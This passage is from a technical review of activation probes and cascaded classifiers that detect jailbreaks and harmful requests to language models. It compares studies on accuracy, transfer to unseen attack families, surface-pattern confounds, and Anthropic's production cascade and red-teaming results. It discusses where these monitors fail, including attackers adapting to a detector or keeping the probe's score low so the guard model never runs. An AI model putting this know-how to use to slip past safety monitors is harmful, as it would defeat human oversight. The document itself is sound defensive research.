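*c* = *W*₁*x* + *b*₁

*g* = σ(*W*₂*x* + *b*₂)

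output = *c* × *g*, entry by entry

Lin and colleagues call *c* the context features and *g* the gating features. The model multiplies them, transforms the result and adds it to the hidden state. Multiplying them can hide a difference between harmful and harmless requests. For example, if one entry has *c* = 4 and *g* = 0.1 for a harmful request, and *c* = 0.4 and *g* = 1 for a harmless one, the product is 0.4 for both. A classifier trained on *c* or *g* directly can distinguish the two requests.

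The team compared each entry's average value across harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts to see which features would transfer. An entry is useful if its average differs a lot between harmless and harmful prompts but little between harmful prompts and jailbreaks. They found many such entries in *c* and *g* but almost none in the hidden states, which they had averaged over all tokens.

ALERT also averages over tokens, but it gives less weight to tokens whose features are far from those of normal text, since these tokens are likely to be part of the jailbreak's disguise. Two small neural networks, one for *c* and one for *g*, then classify the prompt, and ALERT averages their outputs.

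The researchers tested it on AutoDAN and two other attacks, using harmful requests from three benchmarks and about as many harmless prompts. It averaged 96% accuracy on Llama 3, 94% on Mistral and 90% on Vicuna. The next-best detector averaged between 56% and 80%.

In an experiment on Llama 3 and AdvBench, the detector without any of these changes had 49% accuracy on AutoDAN and an F1 score of zero, so it caught no jailbreaks. Choosing the fourth layer barely helped. Switching to *c* and *g* raised accuracy to 94%, and weighting the tokens raised it to 98%.

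Hidden states can still be useful for this task. Doda's last-token probes, also trained without jailbreaks, caught 64% to 87% of jailbreaks. Lin's experiment may have failed because it averaged over long disguises. Although the team trained the classifiers without jailbreaks, it used AutoDAN prompts to choose the layer and jailbreaks of AdvBench requests on Llama 3 to choose the features. AutoDAN is also one of the three test attacks. The good results on other models and attacks are therefore stronger evidence.

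Lin and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but their accuracy and F1 scores imply them. On the XSTest prompts, ALERT flagged about 3 of 39 harmless prompts with Llama 3, 1 of 39 with Mistral and 11 of 39 with Vicuna. On the StrongREJECT test, it flagged about 7 of 64 harmless ones with each model. Many of these rates are far too high for blocking requests in a public product.

*Beyond AUROC* applies a stricter test to an ordinary linear probe trained on 800 plain malicious prompts and 800 harmless ones. It sets the detection threshold using real users' prompts, then tests the probe on 12 sets of jailbreaks.

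| Model | Average AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive target | Recall at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% |

These averages include complete failures. One attack, SAA, combines a template with an optimised suffix. At the 1% target, the probe caught none of the SAA prompts on any of the four models, while a simple perplexity filter caught all of them on three.

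The apparent result also depends on the prompts used to set the threshold. When the researchers set the 5% threshold on instructions from databricks-dolly-15k, average recall on Llama 2 rose from 70.5% to 95.4%. But at that threshold, the probe flagged about 20% of real users' harmless prompts. Measuring false positives only on simple instructions would have made detection of unseen jailbreaks look excellent.

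Adding a missed family to the data can also worsen detection of other families. The same study tested MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with stored harmful and harmless examples. On Llama 3, replacing 200 of its 800 harmful examples with SAA-style prompts raised recall on SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall on the other 11 sets fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, recall on SAA didn't improve, and average recall on the others fell from 47% to about 10%.

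### Forty attack methods

The broadest test, *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, September 2026), ran 40 attack methods on five models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. The methods fall into eight categories, with five methods in each. Five of the categories cover jailbreaks in this report's sense, including optimised suffixes, rewriting, ciphers and multi-turn escalation. The other three are prompt injection, poisoned databases or memories, and backdoors planted in the model's weights.

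Their detector, MechAudit, reads the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer. It compresses these states and scales each resulting feature using harmless prompts for the same model:

*z* = (feature − median) / (90th percentile − 10th percentile)

MechAudit gives each prompt two scores and flags it if either score passes its threshold. The first score comes from a large set of decision trees trained on known attacks. The second measures how far the prompt lies from typical harmless ones, so MechAudit can flag an unusual prompt that resembles no known attack.

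When one method was left out of training, MechAudit caught 81.1% of that method's attacks on average, with a false positive rate of 0.70%. When a whole category was left out, it caught 78.1%, with a false positive rate of 0.66%. Among familiar jailbreak families, average recall was 80% for GCG, 84% for PAIR, 86% for AutoDAN, 85% for Crescendo and 75% for DeepInception.

Guo's team compared MechAudit with four simpler detectors. Two were their own versions of Sentinel and of PIShield, a single-layer probe for prompt injections. The others were a linear probe on all layers and a classifier that uses only short sequences of words and characters. All had false positive rates below 1%.

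| Detector | Average recall, method left out | Recall on its worst method | Methods with at least 50% recall | Average recall, category left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechAudit | 81.1% | 50.4% | 40 of 40 | 78.1% |
| Linear probe on all layers | 90.7% | 0.5% | 38 of 40 | 87.2% |
| Text classifier | 92.7% | 0.0% | 37 of 40 | 91.5% |
| PIShield-style probe | 32.1% | 4.3% | 0 of 40 | 30.0% |
| Sentinel-style probe | 28.1% | 4.5% | 0 of 40 | 26.0% |

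The text classifier, which uses no hidden states, had the highest average recall. The attacks and harmless prompts in this benchmark must therefore differ in wording in a way that carries over between attack methods. The difference may be harmful vocabulary or an artifact of how the team built the dataset. In either case, high recall on a left-out attack method in this benchmark is weak evidence that hidden states contain a general sign of attack.

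Guo and colleagues emphasise that MechAudit's recall is at least 50% for every attack method, because an attacker will choose whichever method a detector misses. That is a sensible standard, but the figures are averages over five models, and an operator who runs one model needs the figures for that model. On individual models, recall was 31% for DeepInception on Llama and zero for one type of backdoor on Qwen.

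The detector also needs harmless examples from the model it protects. When the researchers left a jailbreak category and the target model out of training and reused a threshold from another model, AUC was still 0.915 but recall fell to 5.0%.

Finally, the team tried to predict which attacks would succeed. Within each combination of attack and model, the best AUC was 0.512 for models in the training data, which is close to chance. Pooling the combinations raised it to 0.656, because some succeed much more often than others. Such differences in success rate may also have helped Kirch's probes in their random split.

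### Why the studies disagree

Average recall on unseen attacks is about 81% for MechAudit and 19% to 42% for the linear probe in *Beyond AUROC*, at similar false positive rates. Much of this difference is probably due to training data, since MechAudit trains on 39 other attack methods and the probe trains on no jailbreaks. MechAudit's harmless test prompts also come from its team's own benchmark, while the probe is tested on real users' prompts. The detectors differ too, so we can't tell from these studies how much each factor contributes.

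ALERT and the *Beyond AUROC* probe are both trained without jailbreaks, but ALERT appears to detect them far better. Its features may be better, but it was also tested on three attacks instead of 12, and most of its tests allowed a much higher false positive rate. Testing ALERT at a 1% false positive rate on real traffic would show how much of its advantage is real, but nobody has done this.

When a category was left out of training, MechAudit's recall fell by only 3 points, while Fomin's probe lost 26 points on plain harmful requests. One team prepared all the attacks in Guo's benchmark in the same way, so a left-out category still resembles the training data in many respects. Fomin's datasets come from different authors, so changing the source changes the format and the meaning of the labels as well as the attack. Guo's test better isolates the effect of a new attack method, while Fomin's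 is closer to using a probe on data from a different source.

What the probes were trained to predict explains the most pessimistic results. Both studies that trained probes to predict whether an attack succeeds found little transfer to new attacks, while the studies that trained them to predict harm or the presence of an attack found AUCs mostly above 0.8. These higher AUCs do not establish that the probes detect harm itself. Wang and colleagues tested directly whether they do.

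Across the studies, performance varies greatly between families, and a classifier can have a high AUC but very low recall. The selected Gemini probe similarly caught nearly all known jailbreaks but missed many narrative rewrites. A single average for "unseen jailbreaks" is therefore a poor predictor of performance on the next family to appear.

### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in these tests are new to the probe, but none was designed to evade it. Fomin states that leave-one-dataset-out evaluation does not measure robustness to attackers who adapt to the detector. Guo and colleagues limit their claims in the same way, as does *Beyond AUROC*.

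If a detector catches 81% of jailbreak attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.81¹⁰) of getting at least one past it. Real attempts are not independent, and the model may still refuse those that get through. But an attacker can also learn from each refusal and concentrate on the methods that work. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections by adapting their attacks to each one. Measuring resistance to such attackers requires people or programs that search for ways past the finished system.

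## Does it detect harm or only surface patterns?

A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones by detecting harm, or by detecting surface patterns that accompany harm in its training data, such as dangerous words, certain topics or the phrasing of one dataset. Wang and colleagues (2025, published in the ACL *Findings* in July 2026) argue that probes detect surface patterns. Their experiments provide strong evidence of this for probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Other studies suggest that better training data reduces the problem, but the probes in those studies still confuse harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic.

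### Results on unfamiliar datasets

Wang and colleagues trained support vector machines on the last token's hidden state after the last layer. Each training set contained at most 500 prompts from one harmful dataset and at most 500 from one harmless dataset. Accuracy on new prompts from the same two datasets was above 98% for every pair.

They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the share of prompts each probe flagged. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly (databricks-dolly-15k) contains only harmless ones.

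| Model | BeaverTailsEval: Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench | ForbiddenQuestions: Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
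| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Recall on the harmful datasets ranged from 0% to 43%, and larger models were not reliably better. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts in HarmBench than of the harmless ones in Dolly. Flagging prompts at random would have worked better in those cases, so a badly placed threshold can't fully explain the results.

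The form of the prompts may explain more. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions are mostly questions, while Alpaca is mostly commands, so a probe could learn that questions are harmful and commands are harmless. It would then miss most of HarmBench and AdvBench, which are mostly commands, and wrongly flag some of the many questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both kinds of error.

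### Word counts on familiar data

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the text. This kind of classifier counts how often each word or short phrase *w* occurs in harmful and harmless training prompts. It then scores a new prompt by adding up the evidence from its words:

*s* = log [*P*(harmful) / *P*(harmless)] + Σ *n*(*w*) × log [*P*(*w* | harmful) / *P*(*w* | harmless)]

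Here *n*(*w*) is the number of times *w* occurs in the prompt. The classifier ignores word order beyond the short phrases it counts. Its accuracy on familiar datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

The test on familiar datasets is easy, since vocabulary alone is nearly enough to pass it. The probes don't necessarily use vocabulary, though, because two classifiers can reach the same high score in different ways. The team reports the word-count results only for familiar datasets, so we can't tell which type of classifier would have transferred better to unfamiliar ones.

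*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found the same weakness in other test data. A text classifier based on words and word pairs reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak datasets, but only 0.83 on a sentiment dataset, where meaning depends more on how words combine. A method that uses hidden states reached 0.97 on the sentiment dataset. A high AUC on the jailbreak data is therefore weaker evidence than one on the sentiment data that hidden states capture more than surface patterns.

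### Harmless rewrites, paraphrases and alarming words

The most direct test is to change a harmful prompt's content but keep its form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in four harmful datasets with innocent ones, as in the earlier example about making a bomb and making bread. A probe that detects harm should classify the rewrites as harmless, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these supposedly harmless prompts.

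GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, keeping their harmless content but changing their sentence structure. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The table shows the share of these harmless prompts that each probe wrongly flagged when Alpaca was the harmless training dataset.

| Model | AdvBench: rewrites | AdvBench: paraphrased rewrites | HarmBench: rewrites | HarmBench: paraphrased rewrites |
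|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

In a final test, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions, which contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes rely on two surface patterns, trigger words and the way instructions are phrased.

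The rewrite test was harder on the probes than necessary. The HarmBench scores rise in steps of 0.5 points, which suggests that the team tested rewrites of about 200 prompts, although a 20% test split would contain only about 40. So most of the rewrites were probably near-copies of prompts that the probes had learned to label as harmful. The instructions to GPT-4o also asked for words that sound or look similar, such as "book" for "bomb", so some rewrites may read strangely. The paper doesn't mention checking that all the rewrites were harmless. But any harm left in them should have survived paraphrasing, and the probes labeled most of the paraphrases harmless.

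The paraphrase test also omits one condition. There are two kinds of content and two kinds of phrasing, which makes four combinations, but the team tested only three. For Llama 3.1 8B and AdvBench, the probe flagged these shares:

| Content | Original phrasing | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | About 99% | Not tested |
| Harmless | 79.4% | 4.0% |

Removing the harm while keeping the phrasing reduced the probe's flag rate by about 20 percentage points. Changing the phrasing of the harmless prompts reduced it by another 75 points, so phrasing clearly had a large effect. The probe would still have been a useful detector for paraphrased prompts if it had flagged 90% of the harmful ones, but if it had flagged only 5%, it would have been detecting almost nothing but phrasing.

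The paraphrases may also have passed partly because a language model wrote them. An OpenAI model generated the Alpaca instructions too, so the paraphrases could resemble the harmless training data more closely than human phrasing does.

### Is the fault inherent to probes?

Wang and colleagues tried to rule out other causes by varying the probe. They tested hidden states from the first, middle and last layers of three models, and recall on AdvBench stayed between 23% and 46%. They also tried logistic regression and a small neural network on Gemma 3 4B. All the classifiers reached 99% on familiar data and about 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites. They conclude from this consistency that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm".

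That conclusion goes too far, because the experiments never varied the diversity of the training data. They paired different datasets, but each probe was still trained on one harmful source and one harmless source. In such data, the form of a prompt can predict its label, so any classifier at any layer could learn to rely on form. The experiments show that changing the layer or classifier doesn't make up for bad training data, but they didn't test what a probe would learn from good data.

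Another of their results also suggests that the probes failed because of how they were trained. When asked whether prompts were harmful, with instructions to answer only "Yes" or "No", three of the models classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models can therefore tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in these datasets, even though the probes failed to transfer between them. However, the team does not report the models' answers on the harmless rewrites or XSTest, where surface patterns would mislead a classifier most.

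Asking the model to judge the input can also make a probe more accurate. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, the monitoring software adds a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of this instruction, and the software then removes the instruction so that it can't affect the reply. On HarmBench, which was not in the training data, this raised AUC from 0.809 to 0.911 for Llama 3.1 8B, and recall at a 1% false positive rate from 24.2% to 44.8%.

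An instruction can improve AUC without mentioning harm. Asking the model to sort inputs into classes called A and B gave an AUC of 0.900, and just asking it to read the message carefully gave 0.884. But recall at the 1% false positive rate fell to 4.5% with the A and B labels and to 20.8% with the request to read carefully. The average gain in AUC over nine harmful datasets was 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and only 0.6 on Qwen. The paper does not claim that the probe detects true harmfulness.

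### What more varied training data repaired

Fomin used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model but trained the classifier on all the datasets in a large benchmark except the one under test. The table shows the share of each dataset that the classifier flagged.

| Dataset | Wang: BeaverTailsEval | Wang: ForbiddenQuestions | Fomin: end of message | Fomin: end of template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 41.7% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 97.7% |
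| HarmBench (harmful) | 29.0% | 7.5% | 42.8% | 65.0% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 14.0% | 5.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Fomin's probes caught far more of AdvBench than those of Wang and colleagues and wrongly flagged far less of Dolly. A lower threshold would have increased both numbers, so Fomin's probes must have separated the two datasets better. The difference is even larger on models with 70 billion parameters. Recall on AdvBench was 0.4% to 17% for Wang and colleagues, with Llama 3.1, but about 98% for Fomin, with Llama 3.3. On HarmBench, it was 0.5% to 13% for Wang and colleagues and 46% to 52% for Fomin. Probes therefore don't inherently miss nearly all new harmful requests.

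However, the improvement depends heavily on having similar data in training. When Fomin left out both AdvBench and HarmBench, recall across the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Wang and colleagues' results, weighted by the sizes of Fomin's two datasets, average 36% for the BeaverTailsEval probe and 12% for the ForbiddenQuestions probe. Fomin's advantage over the better probe therefore falls from about 35 points to about 8. Much of the gain seems to come from learning about one dataset of harmful requests from the other, and less from the variety of attacks in general.

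The comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity, because the studies also differ in other ways:

- Fomin's benchmark has about 105,000 prompts, while Wang and colleagues trained each probe on fewer than 1,000.
- Fomin used logistic regression instead of a support vector machine.
- Fomin wrapped prompts in the chat template, and the choice of token position alone changed recall on HarmBench by 22 points.
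- Fomin used 400 HarmBench prompts, some with added context, while the scores from Wang and colleagues suggest that they used 200.

A cleaner experiment would keep the model, token position and number of prompts fixed and add training datasets one at a time. It should also repeat the test on harmless rewrites, which Fomin didn't include, so we don't know whether a probe trained on many datasets would classify them correctly.

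### Tests with matched requests

A probe can't rely on the form of a request if the harmful and harmless requests in its training and test data have the same form. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, whose harmful questions use the same alarming words as its harmless ones. Tsatsos split XSTest into eight groups of related questions and tested each group with a probe trained on the other seven.

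On four base models, the probes had average AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier reached 0.728, and the probes beat it in every group on every model. This is good evidence that probes can use more than vocabulary. It also shows that a large dataset isn't necessary, since XSTest has only 450 prompts, fewer than Wang and colleagues typically used.

Tsatsos then took probes trained on XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, another benchmark for over-refusal. It contains requests that sound harmful but aren't, and requests that an automated moderation process judged toxic. The probes' AUC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier, and the probe on Llama was only 0.03 better than that classifier. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests, 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, and at most 3% of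 ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on pairs of requests about the same dangerous topic. One request in each pair asks for harmful help, and the other asks for legitimate work such as analysis or moderation. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz checked them by hand. The probes were trained on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, so they had the same weakness as those of Wang and colleagues.

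On AdvBench and harmless XSTest questions, Schwarz's probes had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on five models. On the main set of 70 matched pairs, AUC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At thresholds chosen on the original data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. For a version of Llama with modified refusal behaviour, the probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

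The probes responded at least partly to harm, because they scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in about 83% to 93% of pairs. But a single threshold has to work for every topic. Suppose a request to write malware scores 8 and a request to analyse it scores 6, while a request to commit fraud scores 5 and one to investigate it scores 3. A threshold of 4 blocks the request to analyse malware, and a threshold of 7 misses the request to commit fraud. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 23% to 33%.

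Training probes on matched pairs restored the distinction for the three models Schwarz tried this on, so the hidden states contained information the original probes had not learned to use. Text classifiers trained on the original data also did worse on the matched pairs, so the problem isn't specific to hidden states.

Wu and Wei provide further evidence that hidden states contain this information. On all six of their matched datasets, including the jailbreak one, probes made fewer ranking errors on larger models. For true and false statements, the ranking error (1 minus the AUC) fell from 0.18 on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion. Every model received the same prompts, so the prompts' vocabulary can't explain the improvement. But the test and training pairs came from the same process, so the result doesn't show that the probes would work on requests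 from other sources.

### Control tests for a new probe

The first control is the word-count baseline recommended earlier, trained on the same data as the probe and tested on the same datasets, including the held-out ones. Builders should try several versions, because the strongest one in Tsatsos's tests used sequences of three to five characters rather than whole words.

Removing prompts that can be identified by their words alone makes such a test harder. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes a way to do this with WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts in jailbreak form. Each round scores the harmful prompts with a cross-validated text classifier and keeps the half that the classifier separates least well from the harmless ones. Repeated rounds reduced 161,430 harmful prompts to 15,000 that a text classifier could not tell apart from the harmless prompts. Results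 on these prompts show whether the probe uses more than words, but they don't estimate its accuracy on normal traffic.

For the second control, the builder writes a harmless version of each harmful test request and has people confirm that it is harmless. None of these requests should have a near-copy in the training data. The builder should report both the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher and the share of harmless versions that the probe flags at its normal threshold. Schwarz's results show that a probe can do well on the first measure and terribly on the second. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses a similar control for prompt injections, comparing each attack with a clean twin and measuring how often probes flag look-alikes and harmless instructions.

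The third control is to paraphrase both the harmful requests and their harmless versions, which gives harmful and harmless content in both the original and new phrasing. The share of requests that a good probe flags should change a lot with the content and very little with the phrasing. Using several paraphrasers, including people, helps keep one language model's style from becoming a clue. Someone also has to check that the harmful paraphrases still ask for the same thing.

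The builder should measure false positives on at least two sets of hard negatives that come from different authors and weren't used in training, because one set can mislead. Wang and colleagues found false positive rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest. Schwarz found low rates on the same questions with differently trained probes, but those probes blocked most of the matched harmless requests. The builder should also report recall on comparable harmful prompts with each false positive rate, because a probe can pass harmless prompts by flagging very little. When Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

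## How is it used in deployed systems, and what does it add?

Anthropic and Google have both tried probes on real language model traffic. Their published designs use a cascade in which a probe scores every request, and a guard model that uses more compute checks only those with inconclusive scores. The best-supported benefit is a large reduction in compute. The evidence that a probe also makes the system harder to jailbreak is weaker.

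### Why the probe goes first

Running a guard model on every request is expensive. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first system of this kind cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. A probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues consider a linear probe on all 46 layers of a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, which needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

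Running the probe first also makes its false alarms less harmful. If a flag from the probe is enough to block a request, the probe needs a very low false positive rate, and at such rates most probes miss many attacks. In a cascade, a false alarm only triggers a second check, so the operator can lower the probe's threshold and catch more attacks.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, for the probe's score *s*:

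- If *s* is at or below *τ*₁, the request goes through.
- If *s* is between *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, the guard model decides.
- If *s* is at or above *τ*₂, the system treats the request as harmful without a second check.

Setting *τ*₂ above any possible score gives a simpler cascade in which the probe never blocks a request alone.

The average cost per request in the simpler cascade is:

cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

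Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the compute used by the two stages, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that reach the second. Harmful requests are too rare to affect the total much. Suppose a guard model uses 25% as much compute as the main model and the probe uses 0.1%. If 5% of requests reach the guard model, the cascade adds 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35% to the main model's compute, compared with 25% if the guard model checked every request. If the first stage were instead a small guard model using 2%, the cascade would add 3.25%. When few requests reach the second stage, the first can account for most of the added compute, so replacing a small guard model with a probe still saves a lot.

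The drawback is that the guard model can't catch attacks that the probe has already passed as harmless. If the probe misses 4% of attacks and the guard model misses 5% of the rest, the cascade's recall is 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2%, lower than the recall of either stage.

### The 2025 study of cheap monitors

The cost formula comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for less compute-intensive ways to detect requests about biological weapons. They compared probes on the largest model in a Claude 3 Sonnet family with dedicated classifiers that used between 0.6% and 25% as much compute as that model. They scored each method by its average recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the low rates more weight.

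A probe on the average hidden state did worse than even the smallest dedicated classifier. Two other probes performed between the dedicated classifiers with 2% and 9% compute overhead. One used a moving average, and the other used the last token of an added instruction to check for harm, which required more compute. The team also retrained just the last layer of the large model as a classifier. It performed about as well as the dedicated classifier with 25% overhead, at an estimated overhead of 4.25%. The overhead figures for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

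The researchers then used each low-compute detector as the first stage of a cascade, with a classifier based on the largest model as the second. The moving-average probe and the retrained layer cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. When the compute budget was below 5% of what the large classifier uses, the probe was the best first stage.

Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the two stages made different mistakes. With a low first threshold, the probe let through many harmless requests that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged, but few of the attacks that the large classifier would have caught.

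That advantage might not survive a determined attacker. None of the attacks in the test data targeted the probes. About 4,000 were transformed versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and about 2,500 came from people trying to jailbreak other Claude models with other defences, who knew nothing about the probes. The team warns that probes could be relatively weaker under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. If an attacker found a reliable way to keep the first stage's score low, the second stage would never run.

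### A probe that scores the reply as it is written

*Constitutional Classifiers++* developed this idea into a system for production use and tested it with human attackers. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. A reply can look harmless by itself but harmful next to the prompt, so the new classifiers assess the two together. They check the prompt first, then keep checking as the model writes its reply.

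The probe joins the hidden states from all layers at token *t* into one vector and computes a linear score *zₜ*. During training, it averages this score over the last 16 tokens:

*mₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ₋₁* + … + *zₜ₋₁₅*) / 16

Smoothing averages the scores across tokens so that one unusually high score doesn't stop a harmless reply. In deployment, the software uses a moving average instead, so it stores only one number between tokens.

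A probe that scores every part of an exchange is harder to train than one that classifies finished text, because each label applies to the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless chemistry questions, and only one goes on to discuss making a weapon. The shared opening is labelled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training would push the predicted probability of harm during the opening towards 0.5, even though nothing in it is harmful.

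Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by giving tokens different weights in the loss. Let *Lₜ* be the usual binary cross-entropy loss at token *t*, calculated from *mₜ* and the label of the whole exchange. The total loss is:

*L* = Σₜ *aₜ* × *Lₜ*

*aₜ* = exp(*mₜ*) / Σᵤ exp(*mᵤ*)

The weights *aₜ* are a softmax of the smoothed scores, so they add up to 1 and the highest-scoring tokens get most of the total. The full formula divides each score by a temperature, which controls how unequal the weights are, and the team set it to 1.

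Consider an exchange with smoothed scores of −4, −4, −4 and 3 at four positions. If the exchange becomes harmful at the end, these scores are nearly ideal. If it stays harmless, the last score is a serious false alarm. The table shows the loss in each case:

| True label | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

With equal weights, the loss is about four times as high for the good result as for the false alarm, because the probe gave low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. Softmax weighting puts 99.7% of the weight on the last position of that exchange, so the opening barely affects the loss. It also gives the false alarm a high loss, which suits a system where a single flag can stop the reply. If the probe gives low scores throughout a harmful exchange, the loss stays high because the weights still add up to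 1.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people who hadn't contributed to the training data tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each classifier's threshold allowed it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and using both reduced it further. A window of about 16 tokens worked best. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

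This probe outperformed a small guard model and almost matched a larger one that the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Other probes also mistake a dangerous topic for harm, so a second check is particularly useful for such requests.

### Why the probe and guard model do better together

In the production system, the guard model doesn't simply overrule the probe. When the probe's score passes the threshold for a second check, the system combines both scores:

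final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. If an attack scores 3 on the probe and −1 on the guard model, the final score is 1.2, so the system refuses it, even though the guard model alone would have let it through. If a harmless chemistry question scores 1 on the probe and −4 on the guard model, the final score is −1.25, so the system answers normally. In both cases, the correct classifier's score is further from 0, so it outweighs the other's. Combining them wouldn't help if both made the same mistake.

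Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the two guard models ranked the attack exchanges more similarly than the probe and the larger guard model did. Combining the probe with the larger guard model lowered the attack success rate far more than using either alone, while combining the two guard models helped only modestly. All three classifiers had learned from similar data, but the probe used the protected model's hidden states. These measurements don't show which information in those hidden states caused the differences.

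The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the test data, which slightly exaggerates the benefit. This probably mattered little, since equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the larger guard model. In the same tests, a cascade of these two let fewer attacks succeed than the guard model alone and used about one-hundredth as much compute.

### Results in production and red-teaming

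The team measured the production system with a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without affecting replies. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to the guard model for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. If the system had flagged everything the probe sent to the guard model, it would have flagged about 110 times as many requests.

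Anthropic red-teamed the system by offering people rewards of up to $35,000 to find one method that obtained detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. The table compares the production system with three earlier ones, with costs shown relative to the first system.

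| System | Cost | Production traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and guard model combined | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

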